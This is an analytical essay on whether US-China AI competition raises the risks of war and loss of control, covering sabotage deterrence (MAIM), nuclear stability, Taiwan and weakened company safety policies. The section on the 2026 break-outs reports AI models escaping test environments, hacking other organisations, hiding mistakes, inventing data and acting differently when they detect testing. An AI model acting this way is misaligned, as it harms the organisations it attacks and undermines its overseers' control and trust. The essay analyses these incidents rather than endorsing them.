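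Nuclear weapons reduce a declining state's motive to attack in two ways. First, the rival's weapons make an attack more dangerous. If the attacker would lose 100 times what is at stake in each period, a 4% chance of retaliation is enough to cancel even the strongest motive in the table. Second, the declining state's own weapons make decline less threatening, because a state that can destroy its rival's cities will probably keep what it values most, however good the rival's AI is. This second effect disappears if the declining state's leaders expect, rightly or wrongly, that AI will neutralise their deterrent.

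States have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, although neither target could have retaliated with nuclear weapons at the time. China and the United States both have them now. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, especially when many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

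The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Pruet and colleagues describe a state that is permanently behind and must choose between attacking and waiting. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the state loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if they arrive abruptly and are decisive, waiting may be worse. A state that believes it has time to respond is less likely to strike early, so gradual progress is safer in this respect even if it has the same eventual result.

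China might not want to attack even if it were losing. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use themselves. They would then want to spy on American research, and an attack would destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A state that already had AGI might also attack, to keep its monopoly.

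### Sabotage as a deterrent

Mueller expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the harm they would do is obvious. Smaller attacks look safer and are easier to deny. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will turn to them and that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which either side would be destroyed if it attacked the other.

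Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals have reason to stop it whether they fear that the state will lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Their possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, though governments would have to work to keep it stable.

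One requirement is that states know what their rivals are building, first through espionage and later, ideally, through agreed inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots for the public. But Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025) that developers might hide a project or spread it over many sites. Even if rivals can see a project, they may not be able to tell how dangerous the AI is.

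Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that such poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM relies on sabotaging threatening projects, so it depends more than most strategies on recognising them.

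The facilities must also stay vulnerable. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They suggest that governments formally agree not to bury them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. They would also put the data centres far from cities, to keep civilians away from any attack. But Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large, partly redundant and mostly in private hands, so keeping it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult.

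Another question is what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose acting when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, which they call an intelligence recursion. Wildeford and Delaney object that a rival could approach any such threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. This problem has become more pressing. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI companies, but nobody has attacked a data centre in response.

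David Abecassis worries instead that the process might take only days or weeks once it began, leaving rivals no time to respond. In *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to impose consequences on whoever crosses it. He concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

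Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if the transition proved faster. They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but nobody has tested the threshold.

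This example poses a problem for MAIM. Taking down a power grid is a single, unmistakable act, while AI companies automate their research gradually. More importantly, the same American threat might deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney make this point by citing the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to understand each rung of the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. That would help if both sides accepted the ladder, but a government can gain by insisting that it would treat even the lowest rungs as acts of war.

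### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that a state could make a rival stop its AI project by threatening to sabotage it, even if the sabotage would reliably work. Losing the project is about the worst that sabotage would do to the rival, and it would also lose the project by giving it up, so it might as well keep trying. Abecassis makes a similar objection.

Suppose that success would be worth 20 times the money a government would lose if saboteurs wrecked its project, and that it would neither gain nor lose anything by stopping. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above about 95% (20/21). If the attackers could also inflict further damage equal to the value of success, the threshold would fall to about 49%. Sabotage alone therefore deters only if it is almost certain to work, and adding punishment brings back the danger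 of a wider war.

Retaliating in kind has a similar weakness. If China wrecked an American project and the United States wrecked a Chinese one in return, the side that was behind might welcome the exchange, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the critics hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation, when it is a form of pre-emption. States disrupt a dangerous project because they think it is dangerous, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur or whether the threat alone would have deterred the project. They also argue that MAIM can help even against a government determined to race. Protecting a project against sabotage costs money that could have gone into research, and a government that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. Rivals might at least persuade it to avoid the riskiest methods.

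This is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but it gives up much of the comparison with MAD. MAD keeps the peace because neither side has to carry out its threat, whereas MAIM might require repeated attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. They say that if a nuclear-armed government carried on despite the sabotage, its rivals could consider "sober next steps". It is hard to see what those steps would be, other than the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

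The critics also disagree with MAIM's defenders about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this description fits the bid for dominance better, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments now regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. If it does, growing belief in powerful AI would make deterrence possible but also strengthen the motive for war.

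In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending MAIM suggested counting the theft of a model as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Security that prevents theft helps the leading state keep the time it needs for precautions, but it could also leave a frightened rival with fewer peaceful ways to keep up.

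Other strategists propose making attacks less useful rather than threatening more of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, however fast the race moves. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another response to MAIM, also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance.

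Resilience conflicts with MAIM's requirement that data centres stay vulnerable. Mueller argues for resilience on the grounds that better protection and spare capacity, unlike most weapons, threaten nobody. This seems right for modest measures, such as backup power or the ability to trace a cyberattack. But a huge underground data centre would take years to build, and the rival would know that its chance to intervene was running out. In the commitment problem, this is when a state is most tempted to attack.

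### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

Competition in AI could also make a war over an unrelated dispute harder to avoid, for instance if governments disagree about who is stronger. Suppose two states are arguing over a stake worth 1, each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.05 from the fighting, whoever won. Each then expects 0.55 from war, and no division of the stake can give them both that much. If each would lose 0.1 or more from the fighting, they could still find a deal.

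AI could increase such overconfidence because governments can't count it as they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the same possibility could make war slightly less likely, because commanders who can't be sure their systems will work should be less willing to start a complicated operation. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether governments suspect that hackers have compromised their systems. An all-out war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that overconfidence alone is unlikely to cause one, but it could lead a government into a smaller clash.

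Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more that in a crisis each side will fear an attack on its nuclear forces. Suppose a government would suffer damage of 100 if its rival struck first, but only 60 if it struck first and destroyed some of the rival's weapons. It should wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60%. If better targeting reduced the damage from retaliation to 20, that threshold would fall to 20%. Each side knows the other can do the same calculation, which gives both more reason to expect an attack. Making the rival's weapons harder to find would raise the threshold again.

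Short warning times could also tempt governments to hand decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a nuclear launch. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, because those states have the most reason to fear that a first strike would destroy their ability to respond. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge, and in November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans rather than AI should control nuclear weapons. But some nuclear powers may not respect such a limit.

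A machine might be calmer than a frightened official, but it could also miss things that people grasp intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that AI programmed to treat opponents as purely rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Adversaries can also manipulate today's AI systems, and officials under pressure may trust a flawed recommendation. A rule that a person must approve every launch gives less protection if that person has two minutes to decide and no information except what the machine provides.

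In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy lead, describes the extreme case, which he calls a "flash war" after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone understands what is happening. Hotlines between governments might be too slow to help. Mueller is less worried about accidents because he thinks there is strong historical evidence that leaders start wars deliberately. But that evidence comes from wars in which people had time to decide, so it is more reassuring about the next few years than about a future in which armed forces have handed most of their decisions to AI.

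### Taiwan

Taiwan combines several of these dangers. China claims the island, the United States might defend it, and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Taiwan could become a target of preventive attack because American AI depends on its chips. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the supply chain for AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. China could therefore slow American AI by blockading Taiwan, without attacking American soil, and could present the blockade as part of a much older dispute. Washington might suspect that AI was the real motive even if it wasn't.

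How much China would gain is less clear. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, so a blockade would do little to stop a project that was nearly finished, though it would do more against a rival that still needed several years of growing computing power. It wouldn't cut off better algorithms, another important source of progress in AI. China would also lose whatever chips it gets from Taiwan and would risk war with the United States, so AI alone seems a weak reason to invade. AI is more likely to influence the timing of a move that Beijing was already considering.

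Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States build more chip factories at home to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. This would make American AI harder to disrupt in the long run. But while the factories were being built, Chinese leaders could see that a blockade would soon be less effective, and might wonder whether Washington would care less about Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips. Mueller also expects that in a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces.

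### The case for getting there faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, disagrees that a faster race is necessarily more dangerous. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, she argues that wars come from uncertainty about what rivals can do, what they want and what they will not tolerate. She thinks governments are most likely to misjudge each other in the period before AGI arrives, so a slower race gives them more time to make a mistake that leads to war. Her historical example is the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

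Kreps also thinks AGI itself could help, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an adversary might interpret a blockade or sanctions. If different countries' systems produced roughly similar forecasts, their leaders would have a common basis for negotiation. She imagines many independent systems with shared testing methods, since a single system under the United Nations would be politically and technically implausible.

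Reaching AGI sooner leaves less time for war to break out, but this lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk doesn't rise too much. With a 2% risk of war each year, a 20-year approach to AGI carries a total risk of about 33%. Shortening it to five years reduces the total unless the yearly risk rises to nearly 8%. A rushed approach could easily raise it that much, given the pressures on nuclear forces and decision times. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as many people now expect, speeding up would remove fewer years of risk.

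She also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing power and other signs. She acknowledges that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival conceals its own. Brundage's chapter gives reasons to expect governments in a fast race to be secretive and to assume the worst about each other's progress and intentions.

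Uncertainty isn't the only cause of war. In the preventive war calculation, both states know exactly how strong they are and what is about to happen, and they still fight. Leaders who see a 20% chance of losing everything would accept a war only if its losses were at most 0.4 periods' stakes. If they knew that defeat was certain, they would accept war losses ten times as large. Clearer information would calm a government that had overestimated its rival but alarm one that had underestimated it.

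Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let states make binding commitments, perhaps including a guarantee that the winner of the race would leave the loser a fair share. Such a guarantee would remove the reason for preventive war in the model. But the losing state would have to trust it before its rival became strong enough to break it, and the technology to make it binding might not exist by then.

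## Evidence that competition weakens precautions and raises the risk of losing control

A race could cause a loss of control as well as war, but only if competition made developers skip precautions and those precautions mattered. The formal models assume both conditions. Companies' statements are good evidence that competition has weakened their safety promises, and there is some evidence that it has made their conduct less cautious. Nobody has shown that competition caused a particular accident, and most of the evidence concerns competition between companies, not states.

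### How haste could lead to a loss of control

A developer in a hurry may test a model for less time and so miss rare but dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous about once in every 1,000 hours of use. Testers who run it for 2,000 hours have an 86% chance of seeing the behaviour, but with 200 hours the chance is only 18%. They can run many copies of the model at once, so a shorter schedule doesn't always mean less testing. But some tests can't be sped up this way. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can't show that the risk is low. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

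Models can also often detect when someone is testing them, and Rendall and colleagues note that models sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Testers then need to build more realistic tests, and a tight schedule may not leave enough time to do so.

Haste also leaves less time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and a race can take staff and computing power away from this work. *Against racing to AGI* mentions that OpenAI disbanded its "Superalignment" team in 2024 and had reportedly broken a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to the team's work. The paper also gives the counterargument that slowing the whole field might slow alignment too, because alignment researchers need advanced models to study and may need AI to do some of the research. If that is right, a few extra months to work with a powerful model are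 worth more than a delay before anyone has built it. But a race takes away those months too, because developers move on to the next model as soon as they can.

A hurried developer also has more reason to let AI systems do its research. If AI writes code ten times faster than people did, and the same people review it, they can spend only a tenth as long on each change. Checking every change properly would give up most of the speed. In the current version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic considers what happens when AI can replace its whole research staff. By then, AI might also produce much of the evidence about whether AI is safe, and might be able to manipulate that evidence. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for problems, which would help only if that AI is trustworthy.

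Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to hinder public debate and American-Chinese cooperation on safety research. The US government has kept some of its safety work confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which officials review advanced models. The government may have ordinary security reasons for confidentiality, so this is only weak evidence about the effects of racing.

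Finally, a developer may go ahead despite warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Even developers who try to be careful can disagree about what is safe, and then the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will deploy it is 41%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

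### Promises that depend on rivals

The best-documented case of a company weakening a commitment because of competition is Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched capability levels with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. The new version dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

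Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. It now separates the precautions it plans to take whatever its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

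If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6%. If one of them eliminates its share, the total falls to 7.8%. A company acting alone can therefore still reduce the risk, unless it loses so much influence by falling behind that the others become more dangerous. Anthropic thinks this is likely enough to prepare for, but says that the situation "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because it expected such pressure.

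Anthropic had reasons besides competition for weakening its policy. It found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a capability threshold. Some of the security it had promised may also be impossible for any company to provide alone, because it would have to withstand the most capable state hackers. These problems would have made the old policy hard to keep even without rivals. The change in policy also doesn't necessarily weaken Anthropic's precautions. The company says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

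OpenAI had already made an exception for rivals' conduct in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI could therefore lower its standards in response to a careless rival, while Anthropic's conditional commitments would have it raise its own if rivals were careful. Both policies make a company's precautions depend on what it believes about other companies, as in a trust dilemma. If the whole industry adopted OpenAI's clause, every company might loosen its standards after a single reckless release.

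There is less evidence about what companies do than about what they promise. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers to examine new models from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and both accounts could be true.

A more serious case appeared in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. Months later,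 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments.

This is direct evidence that a release schedule took priority over a specific precaution, but the link to competition is weaker because investors and customers can create deadlines too. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a longer Chinese account of the same report, quotes a security expert, Joshua Saxe, who thought OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about securing its infrastructure. Saxe works for another company, so this is an outsider's judgement. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff were worried about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, so some of its weaknesses are older than the commercial boom that ChatGPT started.

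### The break-outs of 2026

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations. Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents. 杨 describes more than ten episodes at OpenAI in which models misbehaved without being told to. Some tried to hack organisations' systems, including US government websites, and others hid their mistakes, invented data or put files on the public internet.

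The causes differed. Anthropic said in its September 2026 assessment of its own four cases that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

These incidents are concrete evidence for one part of the loss-of-control argument, that advanced models can leave the environment their developers meant to keep them in, do harm that nobody asked for, and go unnoticed for a while. Rendall and colleagues cite official investigations of the incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. But the developers could still shut the models down and investigate, so they had not fully lost control, and a catastrophe would require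 far more damage.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about racing. All four companies were competing, so there is no similar company without competitors to compare them with. The tests were also a precaution. A company that never tested its models' hacking skills would have had no break-outs during such tests, and might have sold a dangerous model without knowing it. A company that looks hard for incidents and reports them honestly could therefore seem more reckless than one that does neither.

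Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed OpenAI's incidents on poor security and on careless training that made the models prone to such behaviour. Haste could explain both, but so could inexperience with a new kind of system. The emails from OpenAI's staff are the best evidence that haste played a part, since they show a warning, a refusal based on the schedule and then an accident. But to establish that haste caused the accident, one would also need to know whether the monitoring the staff wanted would have stopped the models.

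### China as an argument against regulation

The US government usually cites competition with China as a reason to avoid rules that would slow American companies, without arguing for less safety as such. *Against racing to AGI* notes that *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. But the plan also recommends research on controlling AI and government evaluations of the national security risks of advanced models.

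CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that in late May 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". Sacks said that winning the AI race meant removing bureaucratic hurdles created by state legislatures and "woke" politicians in Washington. In September, when Amodei and others were calling for a slowdown, Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

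Companies use the same argument. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for measures that would speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. *Against racing to AGI* reports that OpenAI cited the race with China to argue against restrictions on using copyrighted material. Copyright rules have little to do with loss of control, and OpenAI would have disliked them even if China had no AI industry. When a company benefits from avoiding a rule, its warning about China doesn't show that competition with China is its real reason for opposing the rule.

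The same doubt applies to the government, though less strongly. Trump's allies oppose regulation for many reasons, and might have opposed AI safety laws even without competition from China. One test would be whether they would accept a rule if China adopted it too. In 2026 every member of the G20, including China, endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation of AI. This shows that rivals can agree on a light approach to regulation, but not that either would accept strict rules if the other did.

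Competition between companies and competition between states can have separate effects. Anthropic's framework refers to "other frontier AI developers", regardless of country, and OpenAI's staff described pressure to release on time. Neither is evidence that a company cut a test because of China. Congress could relieve much of the pressure between American companies by passing a law that applies to all of them, but it can't bind Chinese companies.

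Competition between states can make competition between companies more dangerous. If officials leave companies unregulated because they fear China, the companies compete without a common minimum standard. Anthropic says that government policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and lists an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for weakening its own safety policy. This is probably the best evidence that rivalry between states has affected company precautions, although a government may want a competitive economy for reasons other than fear of China.

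The argument that regulation would let China catch up is stronger the longer a rule would delay American companies. Suppose a law required a month of outside testing before each release, and companies could work on the next model in the meantime. Each release would come a month later, but the delays wouldn't accumulate. If China is nine months behind, the United States would lose about a ninth of its lead. A law that stopped training for a year would eliminate the lead and put the United States behind. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against compulsory testing, but politicians often use it against regulation in general.

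### Why competition doesn't always weaken safety

Some safety work makes products better. Training on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions, and it helped turn language models into useful chatbots. A company also gains if its agents don't delete customers' files or invent data. Precautions like these may slow a company only slightly, or even speed it up. Customers are less likely to reward work that addresses rare failures they never see, or a future system's ability to deceive its developers.

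Expensive precautions can also spread between competitors. Anthropic says it introduced its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons alone and at reasonable cost. Within a few months of its first safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such voluntary standards in requiring developers to publish their own frameworks. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and it is evidence that competing companies do not always undercut each other. However, the evidence is mostly about publishing plans, and Anthropic expects the precautions needed for more powerful AI to be much harder for one company to afford.

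An accident can damage a company's reputation. After the break-outs, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also delayed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A simple model in which companies always sacrifice safety for speed would not predict this. But the interruption seems to have been brief, because by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second in its index.

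Legal liability works in a similar way, as long as the company can afford to pay for the harm. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If one of its decisions carried a 1% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost to the world would be $1 trillion. OpenAI's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss would be at most $14 billion. Liability is therefore a much better incentive to prevent a hacked website than a global disaster.

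Companies have also agreed to outside assessment. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' and said it couldn't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessors can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes an earlier agreement under which those three companies let the Commerce Department evaluate models before release. The administration that revoked President Biden's order, which had required companies to share safety test results, has thus brought back part of the idea on a voluntary basis.

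The most prominent counterexample is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
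- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest.

The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, and Amodei called it "a start".

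The accord shows that competing companies will accept precautions, or at least promise them. But each company signed knowing that its main American rivals were signing too, and the theory that competition weakens safety predicts that companies will be more willing to take precautions together than alone, so the accord doesn't show that competition is harmless. The real test will come if an auditor finds a problem shortly before an important release. No Chinese company signed, so the accord is also evidence that American companies can agree to some precautions without waiting for China.

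China also regulates AI. Since 2023, its internet regulator has required companies to assess and register many chatbots before offering them to the public. Rendall and colleagues argue that China isn't clearly racing to superintelligence, citing its ambitions in AI regulation. This weakens the claim that any American rule would give China the lead. But the Chinese rules have focused heavily on chatbots' output, and a company could satisfy them while taking few precautions against loss of control.

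### What a causal test would need

To show that competition weakens precautions, researchers would have to measure both over time. They could measure competitive pressure by a company's distance from its nearest competitor, and precautions by hours of testing, the share of computing power spent on safety research, and how often managers release a model over their staff's objections. Companies keep most of these figures private, but outside evaluators with employee-like access could collect some of them.

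It is hard to separate the effects of competition on safety testing from those of other changes. As competition has increased, companies have also grown, taken more money from investors and automated their tests. Surprise releases by rivals could help researchers isolate the effect of competition, because they raise the pressure on a company suddenly without changing its own technology. Researchers could compare testing times just before and after such a release, both in companies whose products it threatened and in companies it hardly affected. To separate competition between states from competition between companies, they could check whether American developers cut testing more after a Chinese release, such as DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, than after an equally impressive American one.

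Showing that less testing leads to accidents would take a different kind of study. If 10% of ordinary test programmes and 20% of hurried ones ended in a break-out, researchers would need about 200 programmes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so waiting for enough accidents would take years. A quicker experiment would give the same model to separate teams, allow some a week and others two months, and count the dangerous behaviours each team finds. That would measure what short deadlines cause testers to miss, but not how often the missed behaviours would lead to a loss of control.

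## What earlier arms races show

Competition in AI is too recent to provide much evidence about wars or catastrophes, so both sides of the argument turn to earlier arms races. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, thought the arms race had made the war inevitable. An older view is that a state that wants peace should prepare for war. Political scientists have tried to settle the question by counting cases. People who write about AI more often argue from the atomic bomb, which is an ambiguous precedent.

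### Whether arms races precede wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) became wars, compared with 3 (4%) of the other 71. But the study had serious flaws, and other researchers could not reproduce the result.

To decide whether two states had been racing, Wallace multiplied the growth rates of their military spending. He meant the product to be high only if both were arming fast. But growth of 18% on one side and 2% on the other gives the same product, 36, as growth of 6% on both sides, so one state's build-up could count as a race. Wallace also counted each world war once for every pair of opponents. A war with four countries on one side and three on the other therefore provides 12 pairs, which are not independent pieces of evidence.

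Another political scientist, Paul Diehl, repeated the test in 1983 with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He counted a build-up when both states had raised military spending by at least 8% a year over the three years before the dispute. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no build-up before them. Diehl found no apparent relationship between build-ups and disputes becoming wars.

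Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then applied Diehl's measure and one by another researcher, Michael Horn, to several sets of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant every time, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. It was also far weaker than Wallace had reported:

| Count | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
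|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, in one version | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In the last row, disputes were about three times as likely to end in war if they followed an arms race. If arming and war were unrelated, a difference that large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. Still, most disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. In newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, war occurred in 21% of those that followed a mutual build-up and 8% of the others.

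All of these counts include only disputes that occurred, so they can't show whether arming prevents disputes. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and another 100 don't. The racing pairs have 20 disputes, of which 5 become wars. The other pairs have 60 disputes, of which 6 become wars. A dispute is then two and a half times as likely to become a war after an arms race (25% against 10%), yet the racing pairs fight slightly fewer wars.

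*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) dealt with this problem by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. Disputes and wars were both more likely when rivals raced, which is evidence against the idea that arming deters. But arms races can explain at most 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992, because the other 66 did not follow one.

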